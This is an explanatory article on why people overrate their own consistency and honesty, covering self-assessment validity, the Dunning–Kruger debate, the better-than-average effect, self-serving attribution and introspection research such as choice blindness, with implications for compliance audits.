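# Why people and systems overrate their own consistency and honesty, and what this means for audits

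## What self-assessment is and how its accuracy is measured

Self-assessment is a judgement that a person, organisation or AI system makes about its own traits, conduct or performance. Employers ask for self-assessments in appraisals, and regulators on compliance forms. Suppose an auditor asks a maintenance worker whether she cuts the power before opening a machine, as the rules require, and she answers, "I follow the procedure every time." Her answer is a self-report. Her self-assessment is what she privately believes about her conduct, which may differ from her answer if she remembers skipping the step and prefers not to mention it.

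To check a worker's rating of her own compliance, an auditor needs a criterion, which is an independent measure of the same thing, such as her machine's power log. Reliability is how closely her answers agree when she is asked again, for example a month later, whether or not they are true. Validity is how closely her answers agree with the criterion. If ten workers with identical logs rate their own compliance anywhere between 70% and 95%, the spread is noise, or unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. If their average rating is higher than the figure in the log, the difference is bias, or error that runs in one direction on average.

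Her sentence also contains two claims that are easily confused. "I am consistent" means that she acts the same way in like cases, such as on a Friday afternoon and a Monday morning. "I am honest" means that what she says matches what she believes or did. A worker who never cuts the power is perfectly consistent. A worker who cuts it nine times in ten and has forgotten the tenth says what she believes but is still wrong about what she did. To describe her conduct accurately, she needs to know what she did as well as be candid.

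A simple model helps to keep the sources of error apart:

report = fact + error of access + self-favouring error + deliberate shading

Suppose a worker actually follows the procedure 82% of the time. She failed to notice or remember some lapses, which adds 3 percentage points to her own estimate. She also counts a few shortcuts as following the procedure in spirit, which adds 6, so she believes the figure is 91%. Because her supervisor will read the form, she adds another 9 and reports 100%. The example is simplified, since in real people these effects overlap (the lapses that embarrass someone may be the ones she forgets first) and may not add up so neatly.

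Each term needs a different remedy. Keeping a diary, or asking about last week instead of conduct in general, could reduce the error of access. A fixed definition of "follow", or a colleague's rating, could reduce the self-favouring error. Confidentiality, a penalty for false statements or an appeal to her honesty could reduce the shading, but her answer would fall only to 91%, because she believes that figure. An auditor who sees only the 100% cannot tell how much each term contributed to it.

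### Answers in the right order, answers at the right level

Validity has two parts, and a set of answers can meet one but not the other. In this invented example, five workers estimate how often they follow the procedure, and the auditor compares their estimates with the log.

| Worker | Log | Self-rating | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 78% | 28 points |
| B | 60% | 76% | 16 points |
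| C | 70% | 88% | 18 points |
| D | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| E | 90% | 98% | 8 points |

The correlation between the log and the self-ratings is .94. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together.) The self-ratings rank the workers almost correctly, with only A and B in the wrong order, but every one is too high, by 16 points on average. If the site requires 95% compliance, no worker meets the standard, though one claims to. The correlation doesn't reflect this overrating, because adding the same number of points to every self-rating leaves it unchanged.

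Suppose the auditor instead asks the five workers a yes-or-no question, "Do you follow the procedure every time?", and repeats it in each of the next two months. All five say yes on all three occasions. The fifteen answers agree, so their reliability is perfect, but all of them are false, since even worker E skipped the procedure one time in ten. Repeating the question and averaging the answers reduces noise but doesn't correct an error that everybody repeats.

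### How closely self-rated ability follows measured ability

Researchers have checked self-assessments of ability more often than any other kind, because they can compare them with tests and grades. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses of studies comparing self-ratings with test scores, grades or supervisors' evaluations. The average correlation was .29. Correlations ranged from .09 for skill at reading nonverbal cues to .63 for language competence, and all but the highest were .39 or lower.

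A correlation of .29 is moderate by convention, but it is a weak basis for choosing between two people. If both measures follow a normal distribution, then of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating is the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation is low partly because measures of performance, such as tests and supervisors' ratings, also contain errors. In the ten meta-analyses that gave figures both with and without a correction for measurement error, the correction raised the average correlation from .27 to .35.

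The correlation varied with conditions that matter when wording a question. It was higher for ratings of a specific skill (.28) than for global ratings (.18), and Zell and Krizan point out that people can define a broad ability by whatever they are good at. Self-ratings also agreed better with objective tests (.30) than with other people's evaluations (.22), and better on simple tasks (.32) than on complex ones (.20). Ratings made just after taking the test correlated only slightly better (.29) than ratings made beforehand (.27). These comparisons are descriptive, and the ones for complexity rest on only two meta-analyses, so the small gaps deserve little weight.

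Differences in feedback could explain the extremes. A language learner constantly finds out whether others understand her, while someone who guesses from a face that a stranger is lying seldom learns the truth. But the language figure may be too high. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment*, which pooled 67 studies, found .466. The overall average seems more reliable, since *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance*, which pooled studies comparing the two, found .32.

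None of these numbers measures bias. As Zell and Krizan acknowledge, a correlation cannot show whether people overrate or underrate themselves, or by how much. Overrating needs its own evidence, so the review *Flawed Self-Assessment* reports it separately from the weak correlations. The best-known form of overrating is the tendency to rate oneself above the average person.

### What people know about themselves that others do not

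Self-assessments of character are harder to check than self-assessments of ability. Researchers can compare some self-evaluations with test scores or behavioural data, and Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues (2019) contrast these with self-evaluations of traits such as attractiveness, extraversion or honesty. One way around the problem is to ask people who know the person, and to find out which traits they judge more accurately than the person does.

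Most people assume that they are the best judges of all their own traits, and *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl) documented how strongly they believe this. The psychologist Simine Vazire then proposed the self–other knowledge asymmetry model, which she tested in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010). In this model, who judges a trait better depends on how observable it is and how evaluative it is, meaning how good or bad it is to have. The self should be the better judge of neuroticism, which consists largely of feelings that others cannot see. Others should be the better judges of highly evaluative traits, because people have a stake in how they rate themselves on those.

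In her account for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reports that people rated themselves both too high and too low on evaluative traits such as intelligence and looks, and that these self-ratings had almost no relationship to reality. Close friends and relatives often gave higher ratings than people gave themselves, but they still rated the smartest people above the less smart. Their ratings resembled those of the five workers in the table, which were too high but in roughly the right order. An auditor who had to choose would find the friends' and relatives' ratings more useful than the self-ratings, even though they were more flattering.

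Honesty is hard to observe, since others rarely see the belief behind a statement, and it is about as evaluative as a trait can be. The model's two rules therefore give opposite answers about who judges it better. In a discussion at the National Humanities Center (2010), Vazire said that evaluativeness matters more in such cases and that self-knowledge suffers. She also agreed with a commentator that whether others do any better depends on who they are. The model thus gives a reason to distrust "I am honest" as a self-assessment, but it does not show that a colleague can supply the right answer. This distrust should not extend to self-knowledge in general, because a review by Vazire and Carlson calls people's perceptions of their own personalities largely accurate, with important omissions, some due to missing information and some to motive.

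### The Dunning–Kruger pattern

A well-known claim holds that errors in self-assessment are concentrated among the least able. For *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), Kruger and Dunning tested participants on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile, better than about 12% of participants. *Primus inter pares effect in high schools* reports that, on logic, this group placed their reasoning ability at the 68th percentile and their test score at the 62nd. The best performers judged themselves much more accurately.

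Kruger and Dunning explained this by a "dual burden". The knowledge needed to answer a question is often the knowledge needed to see that an answer is wrong, so a person who lacks it makes mistakes and also fails to notice them. A student who cannot factor a quadratic equation will have trouble checking whether she has factored one correctly. In the error model, unskilled people would have a larger error of access.

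Low performers can overrate themselves and high performers underrate themselves even if both groups have equal insight into their own standing. Regression to the mean and a general tendency to inflate self-ratings can together produce this pattern. Regression to the mean occurs when two measures are imperfectly correlated, so that people who are extreme on one tend to be less extreme on the other. Suppose self-placements are centred on the 50th percentile and rise by only 0.3 points for each percentile point of actual standing, and everybody then adds 15 points. The average member of the bottom quarter stands at percentile 12.5 and reports about 54, while the average member of the top quarter stands at 87.5 and reports about 76. The bottom quarter overrates itself by about 41 points and the top quarter underrates itself by about 11, although the same rule generated both answers. Without the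 added 15 points, the two errors would be equal and opposite.

Luck on the test makes matters worse. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017), in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, set out the algebra. A test score is skill plus luck. A person's expected score is skill plus overconfidence. Overestimation is the expected score minus the actual one, so skill cancels:

overestimation = overconfidence − luck

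Good luck raises a person's test score and lowers their measured overestimation, so someone who has a bad day looks both less skilled and more overconfident. If luck accounts for half the variance in scores, each extra point on the test will go with half a point less overestimation on average, even if skill and overconfidence are unrelated.

Researchers can correct this problem by measuring skill with a second performance whose luck is independent of the first. Feld and colleagues asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict an exam grade four weeks ahead, with a chance of a gift voucher for accurate predictions, and used first-year grades as the second measure. Seventy-five of the 89 students on the course answered. Less skilled students were still more overconfident, but the relationship was significantly weaker than the usual method suggested. Krueger and Mueller had also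 used two tests, in 2002, and found no effect, possibly because their tests were so noisy. Scores on the difficult test correlated at only .17 when people took it again.

Some of the pattern therefore remains after the correction, at least in one small sample. It may not reflect a lack of insight, because people's guesses can also regress toward their own expectations. Someone who expects to do fairly well and has only a vague sense of which answers were right will sensibly guess a score near her expectation, which is too high if she did badly. *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2021) presents two models of such a person. In one, everybody is equally likely to misjudge whether a given answer was correct. In the other, that likelihood falls as the score rises. The paper then repeats the grammar and logic studies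 with 3,515 and 3,543 participants.

The model in which low scorers are worse at judging their own answers fitted the data better in both studies, and the statistical evidence for preferring it was strong. However, it implied only a modest difference in insight. In grammar, the best-fitting chance of misjudging an answer ran from 45% for someone with no correct answers to 35% for someone with a perfect score, where 50% would be pure guessing. On this estimate, even the best performers had only a hazy idea of which answers they had got right.

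Both sides cite this study as support. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, says it confirms the original explanation. McIntosh and Della Sala (2022), in *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect*, reply that unequal insight accounts for only a small part of the pattern, at the extremes of ability. They add that the two models become indistinguishable once the data are grouped into quarters, as in the classic graph. They seem to be right about the size of the contribution. But they also concede that the pattern itself is strong, so part of the disagreement is about whether "the Dunning–Kruger effect" refers to the pattern or the explanation.

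Dunning has other evidence that does not depend on quartiles. Of 95 medical students learning resuscitation, 36 failed, and only three of those realised it before they saw a video of their performance. That is alarming, but the count would be much the same if nearly every student, good or bad, assumed they had passed. His stronger evidence comes from people who apply a wrong rule. Some people say that £100 at 5% compound interest grows to £200 in 20 years, because they add £5 a year, and they are quite confident in that answer. The correct figure is £265. McIntosh and Della Sala accept that a psychological cause can produce genuine overconfidence in such cases.

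Studies that ask about each answer separately come closest to measuring insight itself, but they have not settled whether the dual burden exists. *Skill and self-knowledge* reports that the information people used to judge their own answers on a reasoning task closely tracked their performance, so poor performers had less information to judge by, yet the paper presents its results as a refutation of the dual burden. In *The Dunning-Kruger Effect*, a conference poster on 383 undergraduates, Coutinho, O'Sullivan and Abuelenien (2026) report that low performers were highly confident in right and wrong answers alike, and interpret this as support for the dual burden. These interpretations are closer than they look, because people who can't tell their successes from their failures lack insight but overrate themselves only if they assume success by default.

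In the most recent challenge to the claim, *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza (2026) argue that overconfidence evolved as a credible signal of ability, because acting on an inflated opinion of oneself harms able people less. According to the University of Bath, they reanalysed large replication datasets with a method that allows for randomness in both scores and predictions, and found instead that the most able people were the most overconfident. This is one reanalysis by researchers whose theory predicts the result, so it needs independent confirmation.

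The right way to correct self-ratings depends on how inflation varies with skill. If it is the same at every skill level, subtracting the average overstatement corrects the typical rating. If less skilled people inflate their ratings more, the same subtraction leaves the weakest performers overrated. If more skilled people inflate more, as Dawson and de Meza argue, it leaves the strongest overrated.

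## Why people rate themselves above others, most of all on honesty

People don't have test scores for honesty, so psychologists usually ask them how honest they are and how honest the average person is. If everyone judged accurately, the two answers would match on average in a representative group. In practice, people rate themselves higher on most desirable characteristics. This better-than-average effect is especially strong for moral traits such as honesty and trustworthiness.

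### What goes into the comparison

Suppose the auditor asks the maintenance worker whether she is more honest than her average colleague. To answer, she has to estimate her own honesty and her colleagues' honesty, then compare the two.

An employee knows her own intentions and the occasions when she could have lied and didn't. She knows her colleagues mostly by what they say and do in front of her, and she may not give them full credit even for that. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) describe "virtue discounting", in which observers attribute other people's public good deeds to a wish for a good reputation. If a colleague reports his own mistake, she may suspect that he wants to impress the supervisor, even though she knows that she reports hers because she is worried about safety.

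When people compare themselves with others, they give too much weight to their estimate of themselves. Zell and colleagues call this egocentrism in their meta-analysis. People asked whether they are more honest than average largely answer the easier question of whether they are honest. The same habit can make them too modest. In seven studies that covered both easy and hard abilities, people placed themselves well above average on the easy ones and clearly below average on the hard ones. *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty* (2022), a replication of the original 1999 study, found the same pattern. Most people juggle badly, for example, and rate themselves below average because they forget that others juggle badly too. Honesty resembles an easy skill because nearly everyone thinks they have it.

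People also rate others lower when asked about "the average person" than when asked about a specific individual. They tend to rate even a randomly chosen stranger above average. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *The psychological reason we judge groups much more harshly than individuals*, reports research in which people saw themselves as moral, other individuals as decent and groups as falling short. Some of the gap between how people rate themselves and "the average person" therefore comes from a low opinion of people in general, but not all of it, because people also rate themselves above specific individuals.

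### Credit for success, excuses for failure

The worker's estimate of her own honesty depends on how she explains her record. People tend to credit themselves for their successes and blame circumstances for their failures, which is called self-serving attribution. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers who blame an accident on the weather but credit a narrow escape to their own alertness. In the same way, the worker may treat a truthful shift report as a sign of her character and blame a fudged one on a deadline, so that she remembers both but only the truthful one affects her opinion of herself.

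*Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?* (Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues, 2004) combined 266 studies and found an average positivity bias of d = 0.96. (d is a difference measured in standard deviations, and 0.8 is large by convention.) The bias appeared in nearly all samples, but its size varied a lot.

| Samples | Average d |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.05 |
| Other Western | 0.70 |
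| Asian | 0.30 |
| Without psychopathology | 1.28 |
| With psychopathology | 0.48 |
| With depression | 0.21 |
| With anxiety | 0.46 |
| With ADHD | 0.55 |

Children and older adults showed the largest biases. A separate meta-analysis of 75 studies by Moore and Fresco (2012) found a positive bias in depressed people too, about half as large as in others (0.14 against 0.29), so the low figure for depression may not mean that depressed people see themselves accurately. The bias also differs between Asian countries, which the Asian average doesn't show. *Culture moderates the self-serving bias*, a comparison of 195 Indian and 162 Canadian students, found the stronger bias among the Indians.

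These figures may overstate the effect outside the laboratory. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution*, which covered the real results of 10,515 athletes, found a smaller effect of 0.62, with some publication bias. Athletes also credited their teams for wins and blamed outside factors for losses (0.63), which suggests that people can make excuses for a group they belong to as readily as for themselves.

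None of this has to involve vanity. Shepperd and colleagues point out that people usually plan to succeed and act accordingly. If the worker intended to write a truthful report, her intention explains why she wrote one, but if she didn't, it is natural for her to look for something that got in the way.

*The Actor-Observer Asymmetry in Attribution*, a meta-analysis of 173 studies, found almost no general tendency for people to explain their own conduct by the situation and other people's by their character. The tendency appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. This reversal is evidence against a related explanation, that people see their own circumstances better than other people's, because they would then mention circumstances when explaining their good behaviour as well as their bad. A wish to look good, or a prior belief that one is good, would produce the reversal.

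### How large the better-than-average effect is

Zell and colleagues combined 291 samples from 124 published articles, with 965,307 participants in total. Five very large samples supplied about 95% of the participants, but the main analysis limited their influence. The average effect was 0.78 (95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.84), meaning that the average gap between people's ratings of themselves and of the average person was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, about 78% of people rate themselves above the average person.

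The effect was larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), probably because traits are vaguer and harder to check. It also declined with age, from a predicted 0.88 at age 20 to 0.44 at age 70. Zell and colleagues give no separate figure for honesty. The evidence that moral traits stand out comes from studies that compare traits directly. Tappin and McKay (2016) cite several in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*. In four of them, honesty and trustworthiness were among the traits with the widest gaps. In another, the gap for moral traits stayed large throughout life.

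Meta-analyses can exaggerate an effect if journals reject studies that fail to find it. One test found that the results were lopsided, but the standard correction raised the estimate to 1.16, when correcting for hidden failures should have lowered it. The lopsidedness disappeared once the five giant samples were left out. Zell and colleagues then modelled how a study's result affects its chance of being published. Their best-fitting adjustment gave an overall effect of 0.72. Their harshest assumption gave 0.50, but it also reduced the effect for abilities from 0.51 to 0.09. They included only published articles in English, so they couldn't examine unpublished failures directly. It is reasonable to doubt that people overrate their abilities by much, but harder to doubt the overall effect.

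*Replication and Extension of Alicke (1985) Better-Than-Average Effect* covered 149 traits and 1,573 American participants. It confirmed that people say desirable traits apply more to themselves than to others, though its estimate of the effect was lower than the original (.54 against .78). However, Ross and Firestein (2024), in *Stumbling upon indirect self-enhancement in free will beliefs*, comment on a study whose researchers expected to find the effect in beliefs about free will and at first did not.

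Critics have also argued that most people can be better than average. Suppose nine workers told no lies last year and the tenth told twenty. The average is two lies, so nine of the ten can truthfully say they are more honest than average. Honesty may well be distributed this way, with a few people telling most of the lies.

A skewed distribution can't explain why most people rate themselves above the median, because no more than half of a group can be above it. When studies asked people what percentage of others they surpass, the average effect size was still 0.62, although it fell to 0.21 under the harshest assumption about publication bias. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* is a preregistered replication, with 1,203 participants, of a classic study in which most drivers placed themselves far above the median for safety and skill.

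A lopsided distribution also doesn't explain a gap between average ratings. If all ten workers correctly reported their own lies and the group's average, their self-reports and their estimates of the average colleague would both average two. If they instead pictured a typical colleague, who told no lies, accurate answers would make them look slightly worse than their colleagues on average. Yet studies that collect the two ratings separately found that people rate themselves better than others, with an effect of 0.70.

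### Separating caution from self-flattery

A harder objection is that people know more about themselves than about others. The worker has good evidence about her own honesty and little about the average person's, so she may sensibly give the average person a cautious score near the middle of the scale. If she is honest and rates herself 6 out of 7 and the average person 4.5, she may not be flattering herself.

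Tappin and McKay tried to measure how much of the gap such caution can justify. Their main analyses used the answers of 270 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The participants rated themselves and the average person on 30 traits, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very much so), and also rated how desirable each trait was. Ten traits concerned morality (such as honest or deceptive), ten concerned sociability (such as warm or rude), and ten concerned agency, meaning competence and drive (such as hardworking or lazy). Half the traits in each group were good and half were bad.

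Participants rated their own honesty at 5.93 on average and the average person's at 4.44. Trustworthiness had the widest gap, 6.10 against 4.30. On average, participants rated themselves more favorably than the average person by 1.46 points on moral traits, 1.23 on agency and 0.68 on sociability. Individual traits did not always follow this order. The gap for "unintelligent" (1.71) was wider than the gap for "honest" (1.49), and participants rated themselves below the average person on "sociable".

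The method relies on social projection, which means using oneself as evidence about other people. Since most people resemble the majority, this usually improves a guess about a stranger, and how far a person should project depends on how alike people are. Tappin and McKay estimated this likeness from how closely each participant's self-ratings tracked the group's average self-ratings. For moral traits, the average result was:

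best guess for the average person = 0.85 × own rating + 0.61

Someone who gives herself 6 for honesty should therefore give the average person about 5.7, so caution justifies a gap of only 0.3 points. People differ more in sociability, where the multiplier is 0.52 and the constant is 1.77. A self-rating of 6 for sociability implies about 4.9 for the average person, so a gap of 1.1 points is reasonable.

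To compare whole sets of traits, Tappin and McKay measured how steeply ratings rose with a trait's desirability. A person who claims every virtue and denies every vice has a steep slope. For moral traits, the slope was .76 for self-ratings and .21 for ratings of the average person. They then calculated the self-ratings that would fit people's ratings of others. Dividing .21 by .85 gives a slope of .25. (The constant shifts every rating equally, so it doesn't affect the slope.) Caution therefore justifies the rise from .21 to .25, and the remaining rise to .76 is excess.

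| | Morality | Agency | Sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness between people | .85 | .73 | .52 |
| Slope for the average person | .21 | .21 | .30 |
| Slope for self that would fit it | .25 | .28 | .57 |
| Actual slope for self | .76 | .70 | .56 |
| Excess | .50 | .42 | −.01 |

Caution explained the whole gap for sociability but less than a tenth of it for morality. Ninety percent of participants had some gap that caution didn't explain on moral traits, 81% did on agency, and 50% did on sociability. Random scatter around zero would also produce about 50%.

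The excess in self-ratings was largest for moral traits because participants rated themselves so similarly on them. Each person's self-rating was therefore a good guide to everyone else's, and people should have relied on it more when judging others' morals than when judging their agency or sociability. They relied on it no more than they did for agency, and less than they did for sociability.

Tappin and McKay call the excess irrational, which seems too strong because only the researchers could calculate how similar the participants' self-ratings were. Tappin and McKay themselves mention that a low opinion of strangers' morals may be useful, because trusting a cheat can do more harm than doubting an honest person.

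More importantly, the study compares people's ratings of others with those others' self-ratings, not with how they behave. If everybody overrates their own honesty, the self-rating of 5.93 is too high and the 4.44 for the average person may be close to the truth, but if the self-ratings are fair, people are too harsh on others. The study gives good evidence that the two sets of ratings are inconsistent, but it can't show which one is wrong.

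### Moral superiority and self-esteem

If people exaggerated their morals to feel good about themselves, we might expect those who exaggerated more to have higher self-esteem. Across 14 studies, Zell and colleagues found a correlation of .34 between self-esteem and the better-than-average effect in general. Tappin and McKay found that self-esteem correlated at .30 with the excess on agency and .25 with the excess on sociability, but at −.02 with the excess on morality.

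The type of measure used may explain part of this. People with higher self-esteem described their own morals more favourably (.34), but the excess also depends on how they rate others. Tappin and McKay suggest that earlier studies, in which people were asked directly how much better than average they were, mostly measured how favourably people described themselves.

*Moral vs Agentic Self-Superiority and Self-Esteem* (Liang, Dondeyne and colleagues, 2024) found that people with low self-esteem felt superior to others only on moral traits, while people with higher self-esteem also felt superior on agency. Someone who thinks she is less capable than her colleagues may still be sure that she is more honest. A modest manner is therefore weak evidence that a person doesn't overrate her own honesty.

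### What people mean by "honest"

Two people can also each rate themselves as more honest than the other and both be right, if they define honesty differently. Suppose one worker thinks honesty means never saying anything false. She never does, but she keeps quiet about faults unless someone asks. Her colleague thinks it means volunteering bad news, which he always does, though he rounds his figures up. Zell and colleagues report that the better-than-average effect is larger for abstract or vague characteristics and for those that nobody can verify, as one would expect if people define such words in their own favour.

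Tappin and McKay reply that someone who calls herself honest by her own definition should assume that most others are honest by theirs. If she still rates herself above them, she is applying a double standard, but that doesn't show that her answer is false under her own definition. Two people's answers can't be compared unless both use the same definition.

### Prisoners who rated themselves against the public

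Sedikides, Meek and colleagues (2014), in *Behind bars but above the bar*, studied people who were unlikely to be better than average. According to Jarrett (2014), in *Jailed criminals think they are kinder, more trustworthy and honest*, they surveyed 85 inmates aged 18 to 34 at a prison in south-east England, most of them serving time for violence or robbery. The inmates compared themselves on nine traits with an average prisoner and with an average member of the community, answering anonymously and in relative privacy.

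The prisoners rated themselves above the average prisoner on all nine traits. They also rated themselves above the average member of the public on eight, including honesty, trustworthiness and kindness, and about equal to the public on the ninth, being law-abiding.

It is hard to believe that most of these prisoners were unusually honest, so the study is good evidence against the idea that people who claim superiority are mostly right. But nobody measured the prisoners' actual honesty, and a conviction for robbery is weak evidence of how kind someone is to friends. The rating for law-abidingness is the most informative because it can be checked against the prisoners' convictions.

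A follow-up suggests how prisoners might arrive at such a rating. In *Explaining the Better-Than-Average Effect Among Prisoners*, Taylor, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2020) questioned another 85 male prisoners, mostly convicted of sexual offences, and 67 men from the surrounding community. They asked about violent, sexual and drug crimes, and for each type of crime, at least half of the prisoners believed that more than 50% of the population had committed it. Among the community men, 27% believed this of violent crimes, 9% of sexual crimes and 30% of drug crimes. A prisoner who wrongly thinks that most people have committed serious crimes can consider himself as law-abiding as the average citizen without denying what he did.

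More of the prisoners admitted guilt than denied it, but most denied having intended the crime. They considered their crimes less planned than the average prisoner's, and less typical of the person who committed them. They also thought hardship had played a smaller part in their own imprisonment than in the average prisoner's (2.9 against 4.2 on a seven-point scale). Their answers fit only part of the usual account of self-serving attribution, because they separated the crime from their character without blaming it on their circumstances.

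### Wishful thinking and missing information

Most researchers now accept that people overrate themselves partly because they know too little about others and partly because they want to think well of themselves. Telling them how others behave should help with the first cause, but the second may lead them to explain the new information away.

Several experiments are hard to explain by missing information alone. In one that Zell and colleagues describe, researchers presented participants' own earlier self-ratings as ratings of the "average person", and participants still rated themselves higher. In another, people who had just received bad feedback about their intelligence showed a larger better-than-average effect than people who had received none. Zell and colleagues add that this could also be an attempt to defend an existing self-image, not necessarily to improve it.

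Chess allows a test outside the laboratory because tournament players have public ratings that show exactly where they stand. Very few people get feedback that good on their honesty. Yet players remained overconfident despite years of such ratings, according to research by Heck, Benjamin, Chabris and Simons (2024) described in UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments*.

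The better-than-average effect also varies by culture. In studies that tested both groups, it was much larger among European Americans than East Asians (0.98 against 0.40). But in the three studies that separated the traits, the groups did not differ on qualities that collectivist cultures prize, such as loyalty and cooperation (0.96 against 1.03). People seem motivated to inflate the qualities that those around them value. Three studies are few, but if the pattern holds, people may overstate their honesty more in workplaces that prize it.

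Zell and colleagues cite evidence that people who rate themselves above average believe what they say and aren't deliberately exaggerating. They will bet money that they will outperform others on a test, and paying them for accurate predictions doesn't eliminate the overrating. People can even deliberately understate their opinion of themselves. In a study that Shepperd and colleagues describe, participants claimed more credit for a group's success when they thought their claims would stay private than when the whole group would see them. Confidentiality may therefore make some self-reports more flattering, because people feel free to say how good they think they are.

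## Why people cannot see the causes of their own judgements

An auditor who distrusts a self-rating may ask for the reasons behind it. Suppose the maintenance worker passes a machine as safe and, when asked why, says the guard was firmly fixed. She knows she passed the machine and remembers checking the guard. But she might have passed it anyway, because her shift was ending or the previous nine machines had been fine.

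People are conscious of the judgements they reach, but often not of what produced them. When someone asks for the cause, they infer one from common-sense theories about what usually leads to such a judgement, and the inference feels like observation. The introspection gap is the difference between what people think they can observe about the causes of their judgements and what they can observe. In the error model, it belongs to the error of access. It isn't a failure of memory, because the worker can remember everything she saw and still be wrong about which part affected her judgement.

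### Explanations that an outsider could have given

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) collected earlier evidence that the reasons people give for their judgements can differ from the actual causes, and added small experiments of their own. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked whether it could have affected their choice, nearly everyone said no.

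People also named causes that had no effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film. Their ratings were no lower than those of students who had watched without the noise. In another experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who acted either warmly or coldly. His looks, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both versions, but most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their dislike of him had made these features irritating, but they said the features had made them dislike him.

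People can misjudge what influenced their answers even when asked about a specific cause. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. The students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers, preferring reasons such as "My mother uses Tide". When the researchers suggested the pairs as a cause, about a third agreed, but their agreement didn't match the pairs' real influence. For some words, nobody reported an effect. For others, the number of people who reported one was more than double the number probably influenced.

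Even when people correctly explain how they solved a problem, they may be guessing. In a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, participants had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically thought of making a pendulum within 45 seconds. When he questioned them, slightly less than a third credited the hint. But some participants were first shown a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them credited that one instead.

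Nisbett and Wilson's main argument rests on comparing participants with outsiders. In a study by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a job application and rated the applicant on four qualities. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk and whether the participant expected to meet her. The participants then estimated how each fact had affected their ratings, and the researchers measured the actual effects by comparing the ratings of participants who had been given each fact with those of participants who hadn't. Outsiders, who never saw the application, estimated how such facts would affect their own judgements.

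| Quality rated | Correlation of participants' estimates with actual effects | Correlation of participants' estimates with outsiders' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Most people know what ought to count as a sign of intelligence, so the participants and the outsiders were both right about what influenced judgements of it. Common sense is less reliable about what makes people like someone, and both groups made much the same mistakes there. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants had relied on the same theories as the outsiders. They proposed that an accurate report should count as evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess from a general description. Researchers have since adapted this standard to test language models.

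### How far the criticism reaches

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged several weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Even when the factor they tested had an effect, another may have mattered more, so a participant who named a different cause could have been right about that cause.

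The table is also weaker evidence than it looks. Each correlation is based on averages for only five facts, and with so few points, a correlation of −.31 is compatible with anything from a strong negative to a strong positive relationship. Averages also hide individual self-knowledge. If one participant liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee, another liked her less, and both reported this correctly, their reports would cancel out. Critics who reanalysed the study found clear evidence that participants had some access to their mental processes.

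*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that the review of earlier research was selective, and that demand characteristics (cues to the answer an experimenter expects) could explain the new results. It also objects that the comparison with outsiders is confounded. This last objection seems right when both groups are accurate, because participants could have observed the true cause while outsiders guessed it. It is weaker when both are wrong, since participants who could see the real cause should not have made the same mistakes as outsiders.

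The experiments therefore show that people can fluently give a false cause for a judgement within seconds of making it and with no obvious reason to lie, but not that people never see the causes of their judgements.

### Choice blindness

Comparing groups can show that explanations are wrong on average, but seldom that a particular person's explanation is wrong. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) write in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* that Nisbett and Wilson's article was widely cited but no research programme was continuing its work. They developed a method called choice blindness to fill this gap.

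In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On some trials, the experimenter then handed them a photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen. Some participants had two seconds to look at each pair, some had five, and some had as long as they liked.

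Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Even with unlimited time and faces that looked quite different, they noticed no more than 27%. Including swaps they mentioned only in an interview afterwards, the total was at most 26%. The rest of the time they explained a choice they hadn't made. Some named features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman, so those features can't have been the reason for their choice. A few gave reasons that fitted only the face they had picked, so some trace of the real choice survived.

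Independent raters found that explanations of swapped and genuine choices were equally detailed, emotional and confident. Johansson and colleagues suggest, as a radical reading, that people may invent their reasons for genuine choices too. The similarity is consistent with this but doesn't prove it, because true and invented explanations can sound alike. In either case, an auditor can't use detail or confidence to tell whether an explanation is true.

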